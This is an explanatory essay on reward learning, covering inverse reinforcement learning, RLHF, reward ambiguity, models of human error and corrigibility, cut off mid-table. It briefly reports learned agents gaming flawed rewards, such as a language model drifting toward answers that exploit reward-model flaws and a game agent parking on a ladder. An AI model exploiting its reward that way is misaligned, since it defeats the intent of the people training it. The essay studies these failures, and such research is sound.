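# Research priorities in reward learning: reward ambiguity, models of human error, richer feedback or corrigibility

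## How an AI can learn what people want, and two ways it can go wrong

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that uses what people do, choose or say to infer a numerical measure of what they want, which a computer system can then act on. Engineers have used it to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced maneuvers and to train chatbots. AI safety researchers hope it could also give very capable systems goals that people would endorse, without anyone having to write those goals down. This faces two obstacles. The first is that many different wants fit the same behavior. The second is that every method must assume some link between wants and behavior, and the assumed link is partly wrong. Researchers disagree about which obstacle holds up progress, and some would rather avoid both by building AI that follows instructions and accepts correction.

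### Rewards, policies and regret

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program or a robot, say) learns by trial which actions pay off. At any moment the agent is in some state. It takes an action, and the action leads, often with an element of chance, to a new state. A *reward function* gives a number to each such step. A *policy* is a full description of how the agent acts, state by state. Because rewards arrive over time, a *discount factor*, a number below 1 usually written γ, multiplies each reward once for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 due in ten steps counts for about 3.5 now. The total is

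R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total.

*Regret* is the amount of true reward an agent loses by following a given policy instead of the best one. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) judge a learned reward function by the value lost under the true reward, which equals regret if the person who supplied the data acted optimally. They explain that comparing the learned reward numbers with the true ones can mislead, because two reward functions with quite different numbers can lead to the same behavior, and two that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different behavior. Counting the states in which two policies differ is no better, since one wrong action at a crucial moment can ruin the whole task. Computing the value lost requires knowing the true reward, so researchers can do it only in tests where they chose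 the reward themselves.

Sometimes a programmer can write the reward function directly. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of chess, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and every other position 0. A reward function for driving is harder to write. Arora and Doshi describe one for merging onto a busy freeway, in which the car earns +1 for actions that bring its speed closer to that of the car beside it and −1 for actions that increase the difference. This reward captures one part of a good merge, but it doesn't penalize the car for cutting in just ahead of the other driver.

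Small errors in the reward can also lead to very poor behavior. Van Roy describes an agent that spends most of its time in an ordinary state and only rarely moves on, first to a stepping stone with a reward of −1 per step and then to a goal with a large reward M, after which it starts again. Suppose the designer gives the stepping stone a small reward of M/20 because it seems like a good place to be. The best policy under that reward is to stay on the stepping stone forever. The true average reward of that policy is −1 per step, the lowest that any policy in this world can get.

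### Learning the reward from people

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, asked what reward function an agent is pursuing, given how it acts. This problem is called inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented three algorithms, two for when the whole policy is known and one for the more realistic case of a limited set of recorded examples. They also found an ambiguity that has occupied the field since, which is that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The set includes the function that is zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same reward. To choose among these functions, Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb and picked the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

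IRL needs someone who can demonstrate the behavior, which nobody can do for many tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people for comparisons instead. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and said which clip was better. One neural network learned a reward function that predicted their answers, while a second learned to act in ways that scored well on it. The team used 700 comparisons from human raters for the standard robot tasks. A simulated robot also learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, a task for which it is unclear how anyone would have written a reward function by hand.

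This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a version of it became a standard part of making chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first train a language model on answers that people wrote, then fit a reward model to people's comparisons between pairs of answers, and finally train the language model to score well on the reward model. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because otherwise it may drift toward answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

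### Why not just copy people?

Copying people is simpler than learning a reward function, because the system only has to learn to predict what a person would do and then do that. There are two main reasons to learn a reward function anyway.

One reason to learn a reward function rather than a policy is that a reward function carries over better to new settings, an observation Arora and Doshi credit to Russell. A policy for driving on dry roads is of little use on ice, but the driver still wants to arrive safely and on time.

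The other goal is to do better than the person. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling*, base their program on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If so, people can train an agent to do things they cannot do themselves. But Paul Christiano observes in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI imitate that person. To improve on the person, the AI also needs some account of which parts of the person's behavior are mistakes.

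If neither reason applies, it hardly matters whether the learned reward is the true one. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. A later method by Syed and Schapire can even find a policy better than the human's, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes, so the distinction between copying and improving is not strict. Still, the two failures described next cause the most harm when people want one of the two things that copying cannot provide.

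### From reward to data, and back

Every method of reward learning assumes that a person has a reward function and that some process in the person turns it into data, such as actions, choices or ratings. The learner sees only the data, so to infer the reward function it needs a *behavior model*, a rule for what a person with a given reward function would do or say. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write this rule as a function f. If the true reward function is R\*, the data are f(R\*), and a sensible learner with enough data ends up at some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = f(R\*).

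The simplest behavior model is that people always act optimally. A more forgiving and very common one is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of an action a is

exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T),

where the sum runs over all available actions b, Q(a) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action a and acting optimally from then on, and T is a temperature that sets how random the choices are. A third common model gives the agent a bonus for keeping its behavior random. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend it with a traveler who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because a missed connection would cost too much.

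A researcher's beliefs about human error also belong in the behavior model. Christiano and colleagues modeled raters' comparisons with a Boltzmann-type formula and added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Under the formula alone, raters would almost never make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other, but real raters make mistakes at some constant rate however easy the question is.

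Inferring what people want from their behavior can go wrong in two ways. With *partial identifiability*, several reward functions would produce the same data, so the learner can't narrow them down to one even if its model of behavior is exactly right. With *misspecification*, the model of how preferences produce behavior is wrong, so the inferred reward function can be wrong even if it is the only one that fits the data. Unlimited data would not fix either problem. Skalse and Abate expect both to persist outside very narrow domains. They remark that a complete account of how preferences become behavior would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioral psychology.

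Misspecification can occur even when no one makes a mistake. In one of the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people compared clips from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy traces this to the behavior model, under which a rater adds up the rewards inside a clip and ignores what comes after it. The raters reasonably also cared about where the clip was heading. The learner therefore treated progress toward the key as good in itself. Marklund and Van Roy have since proposed a behavior model that adds the expected future reward at the end of each clip.

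### Cake or salad

A very small example has room for both failures. At lunch a person can have cake or salad, and picks cake 70% of the time. The learner uses a Boltzmann model with temperature 1. With one choice and no later consequences, Q is just the reward r of each dish, and the probability of cake is

exp(r(cake)) / (exp(r(cake)) + exp(r(salad))).

Setting this to 0.7 gives r(cake) − r(salad) = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Cake is better, by 0.85.

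The data determine only that difference. Rewards of 0.85 for cake and 0 for salad fit the data, and so do 5.85 and 5. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change any prediction or decision about lunch, so this ambiguity is harmless. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons reveal only differences in reward for chatbots too. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this ambiguity by shifting their learned rewards to an average of zero.

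Other ambiguities matter more. The person may prefer cake to salad because sugar is worth 0.85 to them, or because the absence of leaves is. Both reward functions fit these choices equally well, so observing more choices between cake and salad can't distinguish them. But on a new menu of fruit and cheese, the first assigns a higher reward to fruit, while the second assigns the same reward to both. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the reward function to act in new settings.

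The behavior model can be wrong in harmless ways too. If the true temperature is 2, the difference between the dishes is 1.69, and cake still wins. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general version for noisy experts of a common type: a wrong guess about how random the expert is only rescales the reward. (The scale would start to matter if the AI had to weigh lunch against something it had learned about elsewhere.)

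Suppose that seeing the cake triggers an impulse that adds 1.5 to its pull when the person chooses but doesn't reflect what the person wants. The true difference is then 0.85 minus 1.5, or about −0.65. The person would be better off with salad, and without the impulse would take the cake only about 34% of the time. The learner, which treats 0.85 as the true difference, ranks the two options backward. More data only make it more confident in the wrong figure, because the standard error falls from about 0.2 with a hundred lunches to about 0.02 with ten thousand.

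An AI that orders lunch by the learned reward orders cake every day, with a regret of 0.65 each time. An AI that copied the person would order cake on 70% of days, with an average regret of about 0.46. Inferring a reward was supposed to improve on the person's choices, but with the wrong behavior model it does worse than copying them, because the AI makes the person's mistake every day.

The learner can't solve this by estimating the impulse from the lunches as well, because different combinations of preference and impulse predict the same choices. A true difference of 0.85 with no impulse predicts 70% cake, and so does −0.65 with an impulse of 1.5, or 2.85 with guilt that subtracts 2. Trying to learn the behavior model from the same choices, instead of assuming one, therefore replaces misspecification with ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that this problem is general.

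### How much to learn, and what to work on first

How much this matters depends on what the AI is for. Christiano's essay *Ambitious vs. Narrow Value Learning* describes a range of aims. At the narrow end, an AI learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a bug without causing new ones. At the other end, it learns what the user wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if the user died tomorrow. The full version of this second aim, *ambitious value learning*, is to learn human values well enough that an AI far more capable than people could safely maximize them. In *What Is Ambitious Value Learning?*, Shah (2018) treats it as a way to define what an AI should do, and assumes for the sake of argument unlimited computing power and data, including observations of people living in simulated worlds with false memories.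 Even so, Shah says in the discussion below the essay that it is probably the wrong goal.

Researchers hold four main positions on what to prioritize. The first is to study the mathematics of ambiguity, as Skalse and colleagues do, by working out which reward functions a given kind of data leaves possible and when the differences among them matter. The second is to study human mistakes. Christiano urges people who study goal inference for AI safety to pay particular attention to them, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, which models a person who is still learning, belongs to the same line of work. The third is to use richer feedback. A recent example is *MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns one reward function from preferences, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals together. The fourth is to give up on learning human values in full and aim instead for *corrigibility*, an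 AI's disposition to accept and assist correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it, or for *instruction-following*, where an AI does what those people ask, as they mean it, without a complete account of what they value.

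## The case for studying which rewards fit the same data

Researchers who study the mathematics of reward ambiguity argue that a learner rarely needs the exact reward function, only one that leads to the right decisions. On this view, the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found is a problem for reward learning only if the reward functions that still fit after unlimited data imply different choices in a decision the AI will have to make. For the common kinds of data, researchers can say exactly when this happens, and some of the results are counterintuitive.

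### A test for whether the data suffice

Skalse and colleagues use a function f for the step from reward to data. This function partitions all possible reward functions into *reward equivalence classes*, with two reward functions in the same class if f turns them into the same data. Even with unlimited data, the learner can only find out which class contains the true reward function.

They then treat the purpose of the learning in the same way. Let g be the function that takes a reward function and returns whatever the AI needs, such as the best policy in a particular building. This function also sorts reward functions into classes, and any reward function in the same class as the true one will do. The data suffice for the purpose if, for every true reward function R\* and every candidate R′,

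f(R′) = f(R\*) implies g(R′) = g(R\*).

In terms of partitions, each class of f has to lie wholly inside one class of g, which means that f's partition *refines* g's. If a class of f overlaps two classes of g, then for some true reward functions even unlimited data will not show which decision is right.

In the lunch example, the data are enough to choose between cake and salad but not to decide whether to eat at all. Rewards of 0.85 for cake and 0 for salad fit the data as well as −4.15 and −5 do, and an AI that only has to order one of the dishes should order cake under either pair. But if the AI may also skip lunch, for a reward of 0, it should order cake under the first pair and nothing under the second.

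This test also helps researchers choose data. If each of two sources distinguishes between some reward functions that the other does not, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. Skalse and colleagues add that most common sources leave similar ambiguities when they all come from one environment, so they see more promise in data from several environments.

### Potential shaping

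Most of the results rest on two ways of changing a reward function. Ng, Harada and Russell described *potential shaping* in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with 0 for states in which the task has ended. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, the new reward is

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ assigns a number to each state. Each time the agent moves, its reward changes by the number for the state it enters, discounted by one step, minus the number for the state it leaves.

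Suppose a commuter can walk straight from home to the office for a reward of 5, or stop at a café on the way. The walk to the café earns 0, and the walk from there to the office earns 10. With γ = 0.9, the direct walk is worth 5 and the detour is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now suppose Φ is 2 at home, 10 at the café and 0 at the office.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
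| Home to café | 0 | 0 + 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Café to office | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

The direct walk is now worth 3 and the detour 7. Both totals have fallen by 2, the credit at home, so the detour is still worth 4 more. The same happens on any route in any environment, because the credit added on one step is subtracted on the next. Yet one reward function describes a person who wants to reach the office by way of the café, while the other describes a person who just wants to get to the café.

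### Moving reward between possible outcomes

Skalse and colleagues call the second change *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. It applies when an action has uncertain results. It moves reward between the possible results but keeps the average the same:

Σ p(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′).

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states.

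Say that a person who cycles to work arrives dry with probability 0.8 and wet with probability 0.2. Arriving dry is worth 5 and arriving wet is worth −5, so cycling is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 on average. The bus is worth 2, and the person prefers to cycle. A second reward function gives 2 for arriving dry by bicycle and 7 for arriving wet. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3 again, so it predicts the same choices, although under it the person enjoys getting soaked. (Steps that cannot happen have probability zero, so their rewards can take any value at all.)

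### What each kind of data leaves open

Perfect behavior is among the least informative of the common kinds of data. An optimal policy shows which actions are best in each state but not how much worse the others are. If the commuter always takes the detour, the direct walk could be worth 8.9 or −1,000. When several actions are equally good, the person must take each of them at least sometimes for the learner to rule out the rest. Otherwise, the reward function that is zero everywhere fits the data again. A learner that sees only the routes a person takes, instead of the whole policy, learns very little about the places the person never visits.

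A person's choices reveal more about their reward function if they make mistakes of a known kind. With a temperature of 1, a Boltzmann-rational commuter takes the detour with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁵), or about 98%, and the learner can calculate the gap of 4 from that probability. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when some combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The model with a bonus for random behavior leaves the same ambiguity.

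Comparisons can reveal even more. If raters may compare any two clips, their errors follow the Boltzmann formula, and the data are unlimited, then the comparisons determine the reward of every step except impossible ones. The proof uses a comparison between a clip of a single step and an empty clip, whose total reward is zero. If the rater prefers the single step with probability p, its reward is T ln(p/(1 − p)), where T is the temperature. In practice, no one asks raters to compare a clip with nothing, and if all clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the comparisons.

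Comparisons from a rater who never errs show which outcomes are better, but not by how much. Suppose the rater ranks outcome A above B and B above C. Rewards of 10, 6 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 4 and 0. An agent choosing between B for certain and an even gamble between A and C, which is worth 5 on average, should take B under the first set of rewards and the gamble under the second. So when outcomes depend on chance, even flawless comparisons may not be enough to find the best policy.

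| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every best action | Everything except which actions are best | Yes |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal credit in all starting states, and steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
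| Boltzmann comparisons of clips of any length | Steps that cannot happen | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least the scale, and in some environments everything but the order and signs of single-step rewards | Not always |

Noisy data has an advantage only if the noise takes the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise would not show how large a difference in reward is. The advantage also requires a great deal of data. At a temperature of 1, a person choosing between two options whose rewards differ by 20 picks the worse one about once in 500 million choices.

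### Harmless at home, harmful elsewhere

Most of this ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the data was collected. Potential shaping and S′-redistribution don't change the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate therefore conclude that a learner with the right behavior model and unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational person learns a reward function that ranks every policy as the true one does. An AI can use this reward function to improve on the person, for example by taking the detour every time instead of 98% of the time.

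A reward function learned from an optimal person's data has the right best policy but usually ranks the other policies wrongly. This matters because reinforcement learning does not always find the best policy, and when it doesn't, a wrong ranking can lead it to choose a worse policy over a better one.

The second reward function can lead to bad decisions when the environment changes. Suppose the cyclist moves to a town where cyclists arrive wet with probability 0.6. Cycling is now worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 to the person, who would rather take the bus. Under the second reward function, cycling is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5, so an AI that plans with it chooses cycling, with a regret of 3. The AI could not have detected the error from anything the person did in the old town.

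Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their result covers any true reward function and any two environments that have the same states and actions but different dynamics, meaning different probabilities of moving from state to state. Whatever average reward one chooses for each action where the dynamics differ, some reward function gives exactly those averages in the new environment and still matches the true function's expected reward for every action in the old one. In the cycling example, rewards of x for arriving dry and y for arriving wet have to satisfy 0.8x + 0.2y = 3 in the old town. Cycling in the new town is worth 0.4x + 0.6y, and x and y can be chosen to give this any value while still satisfying the first equation. For example, cycling is worth 100 in the new town if x is −45.5 and y is 197.

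The theorem covers any data that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behavior. It does not cover Boltzmann comparisons of clips, because a rater can compare a dry arrival with a wet one directly. Those comparisons leave the reward undetermined only for steps that were impossible in the old environment and are possible in the new one.

Changing the discount factor causes the same problem, as Skalse and Abate show. If the commuter's AI plans with γ = 0.4, the direct walk is better under the original rewards, by 5 to 4, but the detour is better under the shaped rewards, by 7 to 3. Even a change of 0.01 in γ can cause such a disagreement. With a credit of −1,000 at the café, the shaped value of the detour is 7 at γ = 0.9 and −3.1 at γ = 0.89. The direct walk stays at 3, so it is now better under the shaped rewards, although the detour is still much better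 under the original ones.

These are worst cases. The last example needs rewards of −902 and 1,010 in place of 0 and 10, and a learner that favors small or simple reward functions would be unlikely to choose them. But then the result in the new environment depends on the learner's built-in preference rather than on anything the person did. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that S′-redistribution disappears if rewards may depend only on the state and the action. However, a learner restricted in that way would still get the rainy town wrong, because it would record cycling as worth 3 in any weather.

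The results weaken one of the two main reasons for learning a reward function instead of copying people, which is that the reward function can be used in new settings. Without further assumptions, a reward function learned from behavior is not guaranteed to carry over. The other reason, that the AI can improve on the person, still holds as long as the AI stays in the environment where it learned.

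Watching the cyclist in both towns can resolve the ambiguity. If the learner works out that cycling is worth 3 in one town and −1 in the other, the two equations have a single solution, 5 for dry and −5 for wet, which predicts the right choice in any weather. Amin, Jiang and Singh in 2017 and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch in 2021 had already observed that data from several environments reduce ambiguity.

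### When a correct model of the bias is not enough

Researchers who prioritize modeling human mistakes hope that a good model will let a learner infer what people want despite those mistakes. This works for some mistakes. For example, a learner that knows the strength of a person's impulse toward cake at lunch can subtract it. But *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this fails for non-exponential discounting, a well-documented human bias. Even with an exact model of the bias and unlimited data, the learner may not know which policy would be best for the person.

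The bias is in how people discount future rewards. Under the usual *exponential* discounting, a reward t steps away gets the weight γᵗ. Much behavioral research suggests that *hyperbolic* discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, describes people better. Exponential discounting is the only kind under which preferences never reverse just because time has passed.

Skalse and Abate use the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the first three rewards get weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before the person buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home for 0. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

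People can deal with such reversals in different ways. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, buying the membership and exercising. A *naive* person buys it expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A *sophisticated* person predicts that they would go home, so they don't buy it. Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann version of each type, in which the person usually acts as described but sometimes errs.

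In the naive version with a temperature of 1, the person buys a membership with probability 0.73 and, once a member, exercises with probability 0.27. Suppose instead that buying a membership earns 1, exercising earns -1 and the later benefits are worth nothing. Buying is still worth 1 more than going home, and exercising is still worth 1 less, so a naive person with this reward function behaves in exactly the same way. Even if the learner is given the person's exact discounting, naivety and error rate, it can't distinguish someone who wants to get fit but procrastinates from someone who likes having a membership and dislikes exercise.

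This matters if the AI is supposed to help the person overcome the reversal, which means planning with a consistent, exponential discount. With γ = 0.9, the best plan under the true rewards is to buy the membership and exercise, for a total of −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9. Under the other reward function, the best plan is to buy the membership and go home, which is worth −1 to this person, so the regret is 9.9.

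Skalse and Abate prove that the problem in the gym example arises in nearly every environment where tasks end within a fixed number of steps. Whatever the true reward function, another one produces the same behavior but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The proof requires that the person's weight on the next step differ from γ. With k = 1 that weight is 1/2, so the theorem applies to every γ except 1/2. They also prove that, even if the weights agree on the next step, any later difference causes the same failure in at least some environments.

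This result is the best argument that ambiguity deserves attention even from people who care mainly about human error. But if the AI should act on the person's own hyperbolic preferences, including their reversals, the leftover ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Models of bias are still useful, since a learner that ignored the bias would have a wrong model of behavior as well as an ambiguous reward. The learner's model also has to specify correctly whether the person is naive or sophisticated. Skalse and Abate leave open which model fits people best, which is a question for psychology. But they show that even with a perfect psychological model, behavior alone can provide too little information, so the rest has to come from somewhere else.

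### A mathematical theory of outer alignment

Much of this work belongs to a larger program that Skalse set out in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (February 2025). The program addresses *outer alignment*, the problem of specifying what an AI system should do, rather than *inner alignment*, the problem of getting the trained system to pursue the specified goal. Skalse wants to know in what format people should express goals, how to measure the difference between a learned goal and the intended one, and how large that difference can get before pursuing the learned goal does harm. The program also covers which learning methods get close enough, how much data they need, and how they behave when their assumptions about people are wrong. If some error is unavoidable, the last step is to work out how an AI should act given a known limit on the error.

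Skalse's main argument is that very powerful AI calls for explicit, quantitative guarantees that rest on assumptions anyone can inspect, and that testing alone cannot supply them. A theorem that bounds the possible loss under stated conditions could provide such a guarantee, even for a superhuman system. A sufficiently mature science of how neural networks compute could also provide one, but Skalse judged that this field was moving too slowly.

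The cyclist example shows what this approach can add to testing. An AI with the wrong reward function would choose correctly every day in the old town, however long its developers tested it there. The theorem on changed dynamics identifies the unstated assumption behind those tests.

Skalse also argues that reward maximization is the only way of directing an AI that does not limit it to what people already know how to do. A chess program might become slightly better than any strong human player by imitating them, but it needs something like reward maximization to invent new strategies and outclass them completely. Skalse expects the same to hold in other fields once AI moves past human knowledge, even though language models learn largely in other ways.

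The last argument is that the work is going well. Skalse reported substantial progress on most of the questions in a fairly short time. Skalse thought a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" was realistic within "maybe 1-3 years" if researchers gave the work a bit more attention, even without strong AI proof assistants. Skalse conceded that the program offers little help with inner alignment, which may be the bigger problem.

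The forecast range is February 2026 to February 2028, so the early end has passed. The main publications since the forecast do little to support it. Skalse and Abate's long paper, which brings most of the theory together in one framework, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, but it had been public as a preprint since November 2024, three months before the forecast. Their discounting paper appeared at the AAAI conference in April 2025, but its preprint dates from December 2024. Skalse was extrapolating from progress that already included both papers, so they aren't evidence that the progress continued.

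Neither is a theory of outer alignment. In the long paper's preprint, Skalse and Abate's topics for further work include realistic models of human behavior, environments with several agents, hidden information and limited data. The forecast also depended on more people joining a small field, and Skalse planned to spend about two years on other questions. But AI systems can now prove major open results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so the remaining proofs may come much faster than expected in early 2025. A complete theory by early 2028 is still possible. Deciding what to prove may be harder than proving it, since a guarantee about people depends on how accurately it describes them.

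### The objection from realism

One objection is that these theorems describe highly simplified worlds. They assume a finite number of states, unlimited data, a single agent that always sees the full state of the world, and a learner that knows how likely each action is to lead to each result. People, however, act on partial information and among other people, and they are often wrong about what their actions will do.

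Part of the complaint is mistaken, because the proofs work for any finite number of states, however large. Skalse also stresses that the program studies the general problem of making decisions over time and does not depend on any particular training method. The theorems are about behavior models, so they hold for every algorithm built on those models, including future ones.

The objection is also weaker against the negative results than against the positive ones. Simple environments are special cases of complicated ones, so a method that can't guarantee success in simple environments can't guarantee it in general, though it may still succeed in many complicated ones. The positive results are harder to extend, because ambiguity that is harmless when an AI stays in a fully observed environment with a single agent may not be harmless in a busy office.

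Extending the theory also raises new problems. In the standard setup there is always a best policy that never acts at random, but in rock-paper-scissors a predictable player loses. With hyperbolic discounting, the total reward may not exist in tasks that never end, because the weights 1/(1 + kt) add up to infinity. Skalse and Abate therefore restrict their results on discounting to tasks that end.

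The most doubtful assumption is that the behavior model is right, and every positive result above depends on it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and Skalse and Abate call the assumption unrealistic. They have separate theorems on what happens when it fails, but the finding that leftover ambiguity is harmless in a fixed environment does not cover that case.

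## The case for putting human mistakes first

The theorems about ambiguity describe what a learner can find out once it has the right behavior model. Researchers who put human mistakes first reply that nobody has the right model, and that getting one is most of the work. Christiano made this case in the essay on goal inference, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later proved a theorem that supports part of it.

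### Knowing everything a person would do

Christiano considers a plan in which an AI watches what its user says and does, infers what the user wants, and helps bring it about. Engineers can already build such systems, and if people's ability to direct AI fell behind its abilities, the gap would show up early. But the plan assumes that one can describe a person as an imperfect rational agent and then extract the goals the person is pursuing.

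To isolate this assumption, Christiano supposes that the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner must then find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* and considers it wide open, even for a person who makes fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

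The table doesn't solve the problem because it lists mistakes and sensible choices without marking which are which. In the lunch example, it would show the 70% chance of cake but not whether an impulse was behind it. Developers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but the table's predictions are already perfect. An AI can therefore do better than the person only by departing from the table. The choice of where to depart is a model of the person's errors, and Christiano calls this error model "the main affair."

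Simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Most existing models represent people as rational agents with random noise. Real decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so a principled search for what the brain is optimizing would probably return "reproductive success" rather than the values that reward learning is meant to find. Christiano expects a full model of human imperfection to be about as hard to build as a full model of human behavior. Cognitive science might eventually supply one, but it might also show that the question has no definite answer.

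Christiano wants to start on this early because ordinary progress in AI will probably produce good predictors and imitators of people anyway, so safety researchers should work on whatever will still be missing. Christiano ends the essay by recommending that people who study IRL for AI safety concentrate on modeling mistakes, and on what goes wrong when a learner looks for a better policy than the one it observes. Christiano also wants more theoretical research on this difficulty, which could suggest other approaches to test in practice.

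### Good predictions, wrong values

A wrong model of people may still predict their behavior well, so developers can't rely on bad predictions to reveal its errors. Steinhardt explains why in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. If some setting of the model's parameters matches reality exactly, fitting the model to enough data will generally find that setting. If no setting does, the best-fitting one may give wrong values to anything the data don't contain directly, and data about people never contain their reward functions. For example, if a shop's records leave out the weather, a model of its customers may attribute their taste for cold drinks on hot days to something in the records that varies with temperature.

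*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Steinhardt and Evans, gives the example of a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but small errors in its account of the person's plan can bring it below 99%. Developers who pick the more accurate model would then pick the one that is wrong about what the person values.

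They also ran IRL on a simple case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last possible day. Writing it lowers her utility by 1, and the learner has to estimate how much the finished paper is worth to her. One learner assumed that Alice chooses optimally apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally wrote it, the learner attributed the whole history to noise and returned to roughly its starting estimate. A second learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

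Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions across many hypothetical situations, not only those in the data. This would expose the error about boring tasks, because the two models predict different behavior if a shortcut to the goal appears. But it wouldn't help with Bob, another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a long-term smoker who would continue even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he thinks he would start again anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behavior in a wide range of situations. Most people would still say he smokes because he is addicted, and would not want an AI to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that predicting what people do is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning what they value.

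Steinhardt and Evans suggest that an AI could try to predict what a person would choose after long reflection, since people tend to choose more in line with their values when they spend more time and effort on a decision. This would replace a detailed list of mistakes with a single assumption about when people make fewer of them. They add that turning the idea into a practical and safe algorithm is still hard.

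### Any values fit any behavior

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, final version 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann showed how general the problem is. As in Christiano's thought experiment, the learner has the person's whole policy, and it also has a correct model of the environment. A *planner*, in their terms, is a model of behavior that turns any reward function into a policy. It contains all the person's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a person if the planner turns that reward function into the person's actual policy.

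"Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" proves that every possible reward function can be paired with some planner so that together they produce the observed policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy works with any reward function.

Suppose a person orders salad from a printed menu, but cake when the cakes are on display. Most people would say that this person wants salad and that the sight of cake gets in the way. The table compares this sensible account with three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, and with a reversed version of it.

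| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What an AI with this reward function orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Picks the best dish, unless cakes are on display | Salad 1, cake 0 | Salad every time |
| Indifferent | Ignores the reward and outputs the observed orders | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person orders, 0 for the other dish | The same as the person |
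| Anti-greedy | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person orders, 0 for the other dish | The opposite of the person |
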